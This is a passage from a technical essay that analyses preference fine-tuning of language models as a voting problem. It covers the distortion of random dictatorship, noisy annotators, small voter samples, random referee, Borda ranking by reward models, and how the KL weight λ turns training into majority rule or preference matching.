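If utilities have no common scale and annotators never err, the distortion of random dictatorship is unbounded even with two responses. Suppose 1% of people give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 99% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.0001. A's average utility is about 100 times B's, but A is chosen only 1% of the time, so A's average utility is about 50 times the expected average utility under random dictatorship. Making the minority smaller and the majority's preference weaker increases this ratio without limit.

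Noise limits the damage, because people who barely care choose almost at random. Alipour and Goyal study this with Plackett-Luce voting, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. A person names response j as their favourite with probability

exp(β × u(j)) / Σ over k of exp(β × u(k)),

then chooses a second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down the list. Any two responses in the resulting ranking follow Bradley-Terry, so with m = 2 a random dictatorship under Plackett-Luce voting is exactly one noisy label.

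For utilities between 0 and 1, the distortion is provably at most m × e^β. The proof uses only the fact that everyone has some chance of naming the best response. Even a person who assigns that response utility 0 and every other response utility 1 names it with probability at least 1/(m × e^β), so it wins with at least that probability. Ignoring any utility from the other responses then gives the bound.

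They also state a lower bound of (1 − ε)m as β grows, for any small constant ε. Their proof uses the compromise population described above, with m − 1 groups. Reliable voters all name their own group's favourite, which has an average utility of 1/(m − 1), so this construction reaches only (1 − ε)(m − 1), slightly less than the stated bound. The bound is still correct, and a simpler population shows it for every β. In this population, a tiny share of people give one response a utility of 1, and everyone else gives every response 0. The indifferent majority names each response with probability 1/m, so the only valuable response wins about 1/m of the time, and the ratio approaches m.

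The paper's summary describes the distortion as order m, but this can only hold for a fixed β. The example with a ratio of 50 shows that, even with two responses, the distortion grows without bound as annotators become more reliable.

The upper bound is also very loose. At β = 5 and m = 2 it comes to 297, while the true worst case is 2. To see this, suppose A is the better response. Let x be the average over the whole population of how much people prefer A to B, counting those who prefer B as 0, and let y be the same average for B. The shape of the sigmoid curve implies

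p(A beats B) ≥ 1/2 + 0.493x − 1.25y.

If A wins at least half the time, the lottery achieves at least half of A's average utility. If A wins less often, then B wins more than half the time, and B's average utility is at least y/x of A's. The lottery therefore achieves at least a fraction 1/2 + 0.493x − 1.25y + y/(2x) of A's average utility. This fraction is never below one half, because y ≤ x and x + y ≤ 1.

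The same argument applies to one label on a random pair at β = 5. The best response is in the pair with probability 2/m, and the response chosen by the label then has, in expectation, at least half of the best response's average utility, so the distortion is at most m. The distortion is also at least m, as shown by the population in which almost everyone is indifferent. Picking a response uniformly at random also has a distortion of m, so one noisy label gives no better worst-case guarantee than no label, although it does much better when most people clearly prefer the same response.

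Noise has a different effect on metric distortion. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) uses a Plackett-Luce model in which a voter names a response with probability proportional to distance^(−θ). A higher θ means more reliable voters, but θ isn't comparable to β because only the ratios between distances matter. Doubling every distance leaves the voting probabilities unchanged, whereas doubling every utility in the exponential model makes voters more reliable.

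Their upper bound for random dictatorship is 1 + (m − 1) × g. If a voter lies on the line from the best response to another response, a fraction x of the way along, and picks the other response with probability p, then g is the largest possible value of p/x. It is about 1.21 for θ = 2 and approaches 2 as voters become perfectly reliable. With two responses, the bound is therefore about 2.21 at θ = 2 and approaches the classical value of 3 for perfectly reliable voters.

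With many responses, noise makes random dictatorship worse. Goyal and Sarmasarkar place all but one of the voters at the best response, and the other m − 1 responses together at distance 1. The remaining voter is at a small distance t from the best response and would rarely prefer any particular rival to it, but with m − 1 rivals the small chances add up. With t = (m − 1)^(−1/θ), the distortion is at least 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 in large elections. For θ = 2 and 101 responses, this lower bound is 6, twice the classical limit, and the upper bound is about 122. Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, has bounded distortion in the same model. An annotator who compares two responses has only one rival to confuse with the best one, so this problem comes from asking for a favourite among many.

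### The running example with one label

In the running example, one label from an annotator who makes no mistakes selects A 10% of the time and gives an expected average utility of 0.0505. Always choosing A would give 0.10, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.0505 = 1.98.

At β = 5, the wheelchair users still pick A 99.3% of the time. The others have a utility gap of only 0.05 between the two options, so they pick A by mistake 43.8% of the time. The overall chance that A is picked is 0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.438 = 49.3%, which raises the expected average utility to 0.0721 and lowers the ratio to 1.39.

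| How the response is chosen | Chance of A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One label, no mistakes | 10% | 1.98 |
| One label, β = 50 | 16.8% | 1.84 |
| One label, β = 5 | 49.3% | 1.39 |
| One label, β = 2 | 51.6% | 1.36 |
| A coin flip | 50% | 1.38 |
| Always B, the majority's choice | 0% | 2.22 |

Less reliable annotators give a better result here because the mistakes come mostly from people who have little at stake. However, nearly all of the improvement comes from making the choice more like a coin flip. At β = 5, a coin flip would still be slightly better than asking an annotator, and even at β = 2, asking an annotator is less than 2% better than a coin flip.

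## Deciding one question with a few randomly drawn voters

A single random voter can pick an option that nearly everyone else dislikes. Suppose instead that an odd number k of randomly drawn voters choose between two options by majority vote, with no model trained on their answers. The worst-case cost ratio falls from 3 to about 2 as k goes from 1 to 5, then rises back towards 3, even though a larger sample's majority is more likely to match the population's majority.

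### The majority of k voters

Let X be the option with the lower average cost, W the other option, D the distance between them, and q the share of people who prefer W. Under the metric assumption, choosing W costs at most 1 + 2(1 − q)/q times as much as choosing X. If P is the chance that W wins the vote, the expected ratio is therefore at most

(1 − P) × 1 + P × (1 + 2(1 − q)/q) = 1 + 2P(1 − q)/q.

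For every q, some populations come arbitrarily close to this. In these populations, the people who prefer X are exactly at X, and the people who prefer W are almost midway between X and W.

With one voter, P = q and the formula gives the familiar 3 − 2q. With k voters, W needs at least (k + 1)/2 votes, so

P = Σ from j = (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of k. For three voters this is q²(3 − 2q). The expected ratio is then 1 + 2q(1 − q)(3 − 2q), which is largest when 39% of people prefer W.

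| Voters | Worst share q | Chance that W wins there | Largest expected ratio | Largest expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 0% | close to 0% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 39% | 34% | 2.06 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 48% | 47% | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 55% | 63% | 2.04 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 56% | 90% | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,001 | 53% | 97% | 2.72 | 0.46 |
| Everyone | just over 50% | 100% | 3 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the largest possible value of P(1 − q), the expected extra cost in units of D. The share that maximizes this quantity is specific to this column.

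### Why more voters can make the worst case worse

A single voter does badly when almost everyone agrees. If 1% of people prefer W, the expected ratio can be as high as 2.98. Three voters would choose W only 0.03% of the time, which lowers that maximum to 1.06.

Large samples do badly near a tie. Suppose 52% of people slightly prefer W, while the other 48% strongly prefer X. Five randomly drawn voters choose W 54% of the time, which gives an expected ratio of 1.99. A sample of 10,001 voters chooses W almost every time, for a ratio of 2.85. The small sample does better because it chooses X more often, which makes it a useful hedge when the vote is close and strengths of preference are unknown.

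Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, uses an example to show that no rule based only on votes can get the worst case below 2. Two voters disagree about options a and b. If the first is at a and the second is midway between the options, the voters' total distance to b is three times their total distance to a. If the second is at b and the first is midway, the total distance to a is three times the total distance to b. The votes are the same in both cases, so any deterministic choice risks a ratio of 3, while a fair coin gives an expected ratio of 2. Drawing five voters at random comes within 0.003 of this limit.

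A small change to the procedure reaches the limit exactly. The modified procedure draws new pairs of voters until the two in a pair agree, then adopts their choice. W then wins with probability q² / (q² + (1 − q)²), which is the "proportional to squares" lottery with distortion 2. Two random voters agree at least half the time, so the procedure needs at most four voters on average.

With more than two options the limit is higher. Shah cites a lower bound of about 2.1126 for any lottery based on everyone's full ranking, and constructs one with distortion of at most 2.1441. (Shah obtained the proofs with a language model and then checked them, and the result dates only from August 2026.)

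By contrast, the last column of the table shows that the maximum absolute loss grows steadily with the sample size. It is smallest with a single voter, at a quarter of D. No voting rule can improve on this either, because on a tied question the option it is more likely to choose may be worse by D/2.

This statement is about worst cases and doesn't imply that small samples are generally better. Each additional pair of voters makes W more likely to win if most people prefer W, and less likely if most prefer X. A bigger sample therefore helps only if the majority prefers the better option, which is probably the usual case, though nobody can confirm this from the votes.

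In the running example, the majority prefers B, the worse option. If annotators make no mistakes, a majority of three chooses A only 2.8% of the time, and the utility ratio rises from 1.98 for one annotator to 2.15. With five annotators it is 2.20, close to the 2.22 that results from always choosing B. At β = 5, A wins 49.3% of individual votes, so the ratio rises much more slowly, from 1.39 for one annotator to 1.44 for 101, 1.57 for 1,001 and 2.00 for 10,001.

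The difficulty comes from relying on votes rather than from sampling only a few people. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studies random panels that choose the option with the lowest total cost to their own members. Suppose half the population is at X and the other half is almost midway between X and W, but slightly closer to W. A panel of five picks W only if all five members lean towards W, because one person at X outweighs any number of people who are nearly indifferent. The probability of this is 1/32, so the expected ratio is 1.06, compared with 2 for a majority vote of the same five people. With m options, a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² members is enough for an expected ratio of 1 + ε, however large the population. Adding members can therefore bring the expected ratio as close to 1 as desired, which is impossible with votes alone, however many are collected.

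### Squared distortion and the random referee

Squared distortion is the worst-case expected square of the cost ratio. A bound on it also limits the variance of the ratio, which is the expected square minus the square of the expected ratio. It limits the chance of a very high ratio more tightly than a bound on the expected ratio does. If the expected ratio is at most 3, the chance of a ratio of 20 or more is at most 3/20, or 15%. If the expected square is at most 21, that chance is at most 21/400, or about 5%, and this limit falls with the square of the threshold.

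Fain and colleagues prove the bound of 21 for a procedure they call random referee. Two random voters each name their favourite option, and a third random voter chooses between the two favourites. In annotation, two people would each supply the response they like best, and a third would make an ordinary comparison between them.

With only two options, random referee is the same as a majority of three. If the first two voters agree, their option wins, and if they disagree, the third voter decides. The expected squared ratio is at most 1 + 4(3 − 2q)(1 − q), which never exceeds 13. In the population where 1 person in 100 prefers W, it is 12.8, compared with 397 for a single voter. With five voters, the maximum falls to about 6, but it rises to 9 if everyone votes, because of near ties.

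For any number of options, the proof relies on the fact that two bad draws are much rarer than one. Let Z be a voter's distance from the best option. Voters' favourites are at least as close to them as the best option, so a favourite is at most 2Z from the best option. Two cases then limit how far the winner can be from it:

- If both proposers are close to the best option, so are both of their favourites, and the referee can't do much harm.
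- If one proposer and the referee are close, the referee has a good favourite available and will only reject it for something at least as close to the referee.

Z₁ and Z₂ are the proposers' distances from the best option, and Z₃ is the referee's. The winner's distance from the best option is at most twice the smaller of max(Z₁, Z₂) and Z₃ + min(Z₁, Z₂). The square of the smaller number is at most the product of the two, which is at most Z₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₃ + Z₂Z₃. This bound contains no squared distances, whose expectation could be far larger if a few people were very far away. Since the draws are independent, each of its three terms has expectation μ², where μ is the average cost of the best option. Multiplying their sum by 2² gives 12μ². The cross terms contribute at most 8μ² and the best option's own cost contributes μ², for a total of 21μ².

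The referee's comparison is essential. Suppose each of n voters has a different favourite. A rule that asks only for favourites must choose some voter's favourite with probability at least 1/n. That voter may be far from all the others, who may be close together. The total distance from the voters to this option is then roughly n times the total for a good option. The square of that ratio is of order n², so even a 1/n chance of choosing the bad option makes the expected squared ratio of order n. Asking all n voters for their favourites, or even their top five, doesn't help, because the lists don't show that everyone else puts this option last. One comparison by a randomly drawn referee would almost certainly reveal it.

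The bound on the square implies that random referee's expected ratio is at most √21, or about 4.58. This is a weaker guarantee than random dictatorship's 3, though that may just reflect a loose proof. On a plane where each voter's favourite is at the voter's own position, Fain and colleagues use a computer search to show that random referee's expected ratio stays below 1.97, while the expected ratio of any rule based on a fixed number of top choices can get arbitrarily close to 2. They conjecture that the true value for random referee is 1.75 or less.

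Asking three voters for their favourites without a referee works less well as the number of options grows. In the procedure that Fain and colleagues call random oligarchy, an option wins if at least two of the three voters name it. Otherwise, one of the three favourites wins at random. With two options, this is again a majority vote of three, and their bound on the expected ratio is 2.06. The bound rises to 2.36 for three options and 2.80 for ten, and approaches 3 as any two of the voters become less likely to name the same option.

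### What each extra pair of voters buys

One can ask for even stronger protection against rare disasters by bounding the third or fourth power of the ratio. Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020), in *Concentration of Distortion*, work out how many voters this takes. For a whole number r, they define the normalized r-th moment of distortion as the worst case of

(E[ratio^r])^(1/r).

For r = 1 this is ordinary distortion, and for r = 2 it is the square root of squared distortion. Larger values of r give more weight to the worst outcomes.

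If only the sampled voters take part, a bounded r-th moment requires 2r − 1 of them. Suppose one person in n is at option B and everyone else is at A. The total distance from all n people to B is then about n times the total distance to A. With 2r − 2 sampled voters, a tie requires drawing the person at B r − 1 times, which has probability of order 1/n^(r − 1). In a tie, a rule that treats voters alike can do no better than flip a coin. If B wins, the r-th power of the distance ratio is about n^r, so its expectation is of order n, and the r-th root of that expectation grows as n^(1/r). With one more voter, B needs r votes to win. This has probability of order 1/n^r, which cancels the n^r and keeps the moment bounded.

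For a choice between two options, 2r − 1 voters therefore control the r-th moment. For example, three control the second moment and five control the third. If the sampled voters only propose their favourites and the whole population then votes on them, r proposers are enough to control the r-th moment. With fewer than r proposers, that moment again grows as n^(1/r).

The paper gives matching upper bounds for any number of options. The sampled voters name their favourites, and Copeland's rule picks the favourite that beats the most others by majority vote. If only the 2r − 1 sampled voters vote, the normalized r-th moment is at most 17. If r people name their favourites and everyone votes on those, it is at most about 11 in a large population.

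It follows that the chance of a ratio above c is at most (17/c)^r when only the sampled voters take part. With nine voters, for example, the ratio exceeds 34 at most 1 time in 32. This bound is very loose for two options, where the ratio can exceed 34 only if fewer than 5.7% of people prefer W. In that case, W wins a majority of nine voters less than once in 15,000 draws. The result is mainly useful for showing how the risk falls as voters are added. For large c, each added pair of voters divides the bound by c/17, regardless of how many people or options there are.

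The paper also simulates these procedures on data from a 2015 vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 945 people each chose a set of projects within a budget of $600,000. In 1,000 runs of each procedure, adding a few voters to a single random one made the outcome's average distance from people's preferences much less variable, and lower overall. This is encouraging for ordinary populations, though the simulation computed these distances from how much people's chosen projects overlapped and did not measure them directly.

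### Expected cost and high-probability guarantees

A high-probability guarantee limits how often the ratio may exceed some level, such as a guarantee that the ratio is at most 3.1 in 99% of draws. This requires far more voters than a good expected ratio does.

Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, show that guaranteeing a ratio of at most 3 + ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε², even with two options. Suppose 45% of people prefer W to X. W's total distance from everyone could then be 3.44 times X's, so guaranteeing a ratio of at most 3.1 requires identifying W as the minority's choice. Distinguishing a 45% share from a 55% share is a standard statistical problem, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

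A ratio above 3.1 is possible only if fewer than 48.8% of people prefer W. At that share, a majority vote needs about 9,100 voters to keep W's chance of winning below 1%. Raising the limit from 3.1 to 4 reduces this to about 130 voters, because the vote then has to reject W only when its support is below 40%. Five voters are far too few for either limit, even though their expected ratio never exceeds 2.003.

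The two kinds of guarantee also have different limits. On a tied question, a coin flip has an expected ratio of 2, but the ratio may be 3 in half of the draws. The other half lowers the average but doesn't improve a high-probability guarantee. No rule based on votes can guarantee a ratio below 3 with a probability above one half, because the option it chooses at least half the time may be the one with a ratio of 3. Hedging near a tie is therefore useful only to someone who cares about the average over many decisions.

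With m options, Copeland's rule achieves a distortion of 5 + ε using a sample of order log(m/δ)/ε². Anagnostides and colleagues reach 3 + ε with a different rule and a sample proportional to m. Caragiannis and colleagues claim that a sample logarithmic in m is also enough for 3 + ε, but their main theorem bounds the expected cost, so the two results are not directly comparable. In all three results, voters rank every option, and the required sample doesn't depend on population size.

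An even stricter requirement is that the limit hold for every possible draw. Uniform sampling can't meet it. If 5 people out of 10,000 are at one option and the rest are at the other, a panel might consist of exactly those 5, and the ratio would be 1,999. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that groups people by similarity and draws one from each group. Everyone still has the same chance of selection, and the ratio is at most 127 for every possible panel of three or more. However, the organizers must know how similar people are, and the panel must decide by costs.

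Another way is to consult everyone and randomize only over the options. A maximal lottery does this, and no other lottery beats it in expected pairwise votes. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, prove that every option a maximal lottery can select has a ratio below 8.124.

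## Why training on many random labels approaches a deterministic rule

If developers keep drawing new annotators for the same two responses and train on all of the labels, the share of labels that each response wins approaches its win rate in the population. The best-fitting reward model depends only on these shares, so two developers who recruit different people from the same population end up with almost the same scores. The finished policy may still choose its responses at random.

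### From labels to win rates

If n annotators compare a with b and a wins a share q of their labels, this pair adds

n × [q × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − q) × log σ(r(b) − r(a))]

to the log-likelihood. By the law of large numbers, q approaches p(a beats b) as n grows. With a true win rate of 60%, q typically misses by about 5 percentage points after 100 labels and by half a point after 10,000. The factor n stretches the sum without moving its peak. With several pairs, the peak also depends on how the labels are spread over the pairs. In the limit the fit therefore depends on the win rates and on how often each pair appears, and on nothing else.

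The rule approaches a deterministic one only if the labels come from many people. If one annotator labels the pair 10,000 times, q approaches that person's own choice probability, and the result still depends just as much on which annotator was drawn.

### Why fitted scores follow Borda scores

*Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, proves that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores. Take m responses, compare every pair equally often, and let each response have any score at all. At the best fit, a tiny change in one score leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so its derivative with respect to r(a) is zero:

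Σ over c ≠ a of [p(a beats c) − σ(r(a) − r(c))] = 0.

The win rates that the model predicts for a therefore have the right total, even if each one is wrong.

The ranking follows from this condition. Let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all m responses c. For t = r(a), the sum includes a's comparison with itself, which adds σ(0) = 1/2, so

F(r(a)) = 1/2 + (m − 1) × (Borda score of a).

F is the same function for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Zermelo, and its later rediscovery to Bradley and Terry and to Ford. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the same result holds for DPO, with the ratio π/π_ref in place of r.

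Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X > Y > Z, 40% rank them Y > Z > X, and nobody makes mistakes. X beats each of the others 60% of the time and Y always beats Z, which gives X, Y and Z Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The best fit gives them scores of about 1.24, 1.55 and 0, so it predicts that X beats Y 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

| Procedure (even reference policy) | X | Y | Z |
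|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| One label on one random pair | 40% | 46.7% | 13.3% |
| Many labels, λ = 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| Many labels, λ = 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | almost 0% |
| Many labels, λ close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A single label on a random pair picks each response with probability proportional to its Borda score. Many labels and a small λ pick the response with the highest Borda score nearly every time. Here that is Y, although a majority prefers X to both alternatives. (The Borda winner need not have the highest average utility either.)

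### Unanimous and unbalanced comparisons

The theorem requires a best fit, which doesn't exist if everyone prefers one response to all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists, and this penalty preserves the Borda order.

The theorem also assumes balanced pairs. If the developers sample both candidates independently from some distribution, the result still holds, but the Borda score becomes an average weighted by that distribution, so the winner can depend on which responses they sample. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. It beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons, but the first beats the third more often than the second does (57% against 52%). If the first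 two are equally common among the candidates, raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% moves the top Borda score from the second response to the first. This happens even with infinitely many labels, so collecting more data doesn't help.

The same sensitivity appears in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the four answers changed which one came first.

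With other patterns of comparison, even the weighted Borda order can differ from the model's ranking. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 90% of the time, and nobody compares X with Z. Borda ranks Y above X because Y's average win rate is 65% and X's is 60%. But the model can fit both comparisons exactly and gives X the higher score, since X faced only the stronger opponent. That seems like a better ranking than Borda's.

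### How much randomness λ leaves in the policy

With two responses and many labels, the fitted gap r(a) − r(b) is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is a's win rate. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / λ), so with an even reference policy the odds of a are (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ). Hence

π(a) = p^(1/λ) / (p^(1/λ) + (1 − p)^(1/λ)).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same formula, with an extra factor for the reference policy, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The match with voting rules below is calculated from the formula, assuming that annotators make no mistakes, and is not one of their theorems.

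At λ = 1 the formula gives π(a) = p, which is random dictatorship. At λ = 1/2 it gives p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), the proportional-to-squares rule from Anshelevich and Postl. As λ approaches 0, the response with more than half the votes receives all the probability.

| λ | Win rate 51% | Win rate 60% | Win rate 80% | Metric distortion, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random dictatorship) | 51% | 60% | 80% | 3 |
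| 1/2 (proportional to squares) | 52.0% | 69.2% | 94.1% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.9999% | 2.44 |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2.89 |
| close to 0 (majority rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |

For p = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, 0.6^10 is 0.006047 and 0.4^10 is 0.000105, so a gets 0.006047 / 0.006152 = 98.3%. The last column substitutes the formula into the bound 1 + 2P(1 − q)/q for two responses and takes the maximum over q. With k = 1/λ, this maximum is 1 + 2(k − 1)^((k − 1)/k) / k, which is smallest at k = 2.

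Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range the policy is close to majority rule unless the vote is nearly tied. In the running example, if annotators make no mistakes, A wins 10% of the labels, and at λ = 0.1 the policy almost never returns it, for a utility ratio of 2.22. At β = 5 the vote is nearly tied, with A winning 49.3% of the labels. The policy returns A for 43% of requests at λ = 0.1 (a ratio of 1.45) and for 6.6% at λ = 0.01 (a ratio of 2.06).

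Only the ratio of the score gap to λ matters, so a published value of λ means little without the scale of the scores. Halving every score before the last stage has the same effect as doubling λ.

An uneven reference policy also changes the odds. If it makes b 99 times as likely as a, and 60% of people prefer a, the tuned policy returns a 1.5% of the time at λ = 1 and 37% of the time at λ = 0.1. Random dictatorship would return a 60% of the time, so the policy at λ = 1 is far from it. Even at λ = 0.1, the majority's choice is still the less likely response.

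### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for a policy that virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, and attribute it mainly to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response almost no probability, so will the tuned policy. A small λ has a similar effect. At λ = 0.1, a win rate of 61.3% gives a response 99% of the probability.

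They propose "preference matching" as the alternative target, meaning a policy with π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses this reproduces the win rate exactly. To reach it, the developers drop the KL penalty and maximise

(average score of the responses) + (entropy of π),

where the entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This sum equals a constant minus the KL divergence from π to the matching policy, so it is largest when the two coincide. Up to terms that don't affect the optimum, Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty on π achieves matching for every reward model.

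The method failed badly when first tried on a small model, OPT-1.3B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. One sample from a larger model, Llama-2-7B, repeats the word "thank" over and over. Nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to text that the reference policy finds reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

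This modified method reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. This is an improvement on the paper's own metric, but the policy's preferences were still far from matching the reward model's. The policy's responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on Llama-2-7B, and the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so it isn't clear that the output became more varied.

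The metric has a weakness because it compares the probabilities of two exact wordings. A particular long response is far less probable than a particular short one, since each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A model could express two views equally often, in many different wordings, and still appear to have collapsed onto one of them when the metric compares a single pair of sampled responses.

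Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but give entropy its own weight, η:

(average score) + η × (entropy of π) + λ × (average of log π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(λ/η) × exp(r/η). Setting η = λ recovers ordinary RLHF, and η = 1 gives each response a probability proportional to its support times a weakened form of the reference policy. In experiments on Mistral-7B, intermediate values of η worked best, and quality fell as η approached 1. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's next-word probabilities, did worse. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO-trained model already produced many non-words. Undoing λ = 0.1 this way would take a temperature of 10, even for one-word responses.

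The loss of diversity comes from giving the KL penalty a small weight, so blaming the penalty itself is somewhat misleading. With no penalty, the policy would return the top-scoring response every time, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that in planning tasks, diversity keeps declining without the penalty.

Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy toward a maximal lottery over responses. If 60% of people prefer a to b, always returning a beats any mixture of the two, so the policy never returns b. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves a general impossibility result for preference matching in this setting. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines whether Nash learning can preserve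 minority preferences. It can do so only if no response beats every other by majority.

### Whether a policy should reproduce disagreement

The case for matching is strongest when people will sample many responses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A matched policy uses coordinates at least once in five attempts 92% of the time, compared with 8% at λ = 0.1.

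There is also a fairness argument for using a lottery. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a political question, they arguably shouldn't get it every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) turns this idea into axioms, under which a group can guarantee its favourite only if it makes up the whole population. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also treats the choice of lottery as a decision to make openly, but its title refers to a different lottery, the maximal lottery.

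However, a policy that matches annotators' preferences gives wrong answers to factual questions as often as annotators prefer them. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want matching only where there is no single correct answer. But one λ or η usually applies to the whole dataset, and with one label per prompt, there is no way to tell from the dataset which prompts are matters of opinion. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise explains why quality fell near full proportionality. If dissenting labels are mistakes, exaggerating the majority preference removes their influence.

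Matching doesn't maximize average utility either. A lottery's average utility is a weighted average over its responses, so it can never exceed that of the best response. If 60% of people prefer a and both sides care equally, always returning a gives 60% of people what they want, while a matched policy gives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% what they want. Randomizing makes sense as a hedge when nobody knows which side cares more, but under the metric assumption, λ = 1/2 is then a better hedge than λ = 1.

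It is also unclear what the policy should match. Halpern and colleagues emphasize that a model can produce many near-duplicates of an answer. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but the candidates include three wordings of the first and one of the second. All four have the same score, so the matched policy gives the first answer 75% of the time.

Some examples in favour of matching don't really call for a random answer. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know what proportion of people prefer each, and stating those proportions is more useful than recommending each dish at the right frequency. Likewise, a single good answer to a question about inequality can explain several policies. I would therefore limit matching to questions of taste or opinion that no single response can cover well,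 and to tasks where people sample repeatedly.

### Prompts with only one label

With one label per prompt, the share of wins never gets close to the win rate. If the model also has separate scores for each prompt, the policy returns each annotator's pick for every value of λ, as in the earlier two-city example. A penalty on large scores barely changes this when λ is small, since a score gap of 2 at λ = 0.1 still multiplies the odds by about 485 million.

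With shared weights, training on many random labels again approaches a deterministic rule. Suppose 10,000 cities each have one label from a different person, 10% of the labels favour the itinerary with wheelchair access, and the model has a single weight for that feature. The fitted weight is log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2. Every city then gets the accessible itinerary 10% of the time at λ = 1 and almost never at λ = 0.1. With separate scores, about 1,000 cities would always get it. The shared weight pools all 10,000 labels into one election, which the minority loses in every city.

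Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, because a large network can learn general patterns and also memorise individual labels.

### Stopping training early

Developers often stop training before the fit is complete. With balanced pairs, unrestricted scores that start out equal and small training steps, this doesn't change the Borda order. Each score moves at a rate proportional to

Σ over c ≠ a of [p(a beats c) − σ(r(a) − r(c))].

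At the start every σ is 1/2, so each response's score changes in proportion to its Borda score minus 1/2. If two responses' scores later became equal, the response with the higher Borda score would be rising faster at that moment, so it could never fall behind.

Early stopping changes the size of the gaps between responses. With two responses, stopping when the gap is half its final size has the same effect as doubling λ. At λ = 0.1, a response with a 60% win rate then gets a probability of 88.4% instead of 98.3%. Early stopping also limits memorisation, because every label updates a weight that 10,000 prompts share, while only one label updates a weight specific to a single prompt.

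The developers can also stop the last stage early, which leaves the policy between the reference policy and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI does this. They argue that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the policy towards the same optimum.

### A model that cannot fit every prompt

The Borda theorem assumes that every response to every prompt can have its own score. Suppose instead that the same weight for wheelchair access applies to both Lisbon, where 60% of people prefer the accessible itinerary, and Kyoto, where 30% do. With equal numbers of labels from each city, the fitted weight matches the average win rate of 45%. At λ = 0.1, the model then produces the accessible itinerary 11.8% of the time for each city. With separate scores, it would do so 98.3% of the time for Lisbon and 0.02% of the time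 for Kyoto.

More labels still make the outcome predictable here, because the average settles at 45% whoever the annotators are. But training no longer approaches the Borda rule on each prompt, and the rule it does approach can overrule a clear local majority. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses the general version of this problem, in which preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and standard voting axioms can still fail.

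## Which guarantees of random dictatorship survive training

Random dictatorship can produce poor outcomes in the worst case, but no voter can gain by misreporting, and every voter has the same chance of deciding the result. Preference fine-tuning with randomly assigned annotators starts with the same kind of random draw. Whether it keeps these two properties depends on how training uses the labels.

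### Gibbard's theorem

A randomized voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can raise their expected utility by reporting a false ranking, whatever the other voters report. This must hold for every utility function that agrees with the voter's true ranking.

Allan Gibbard characterized these rules in 1977. Suppose there are at least three options and voters can have any strict ranking of them. Then, as *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) puts the result, every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of strategyproof rules of two kinds:

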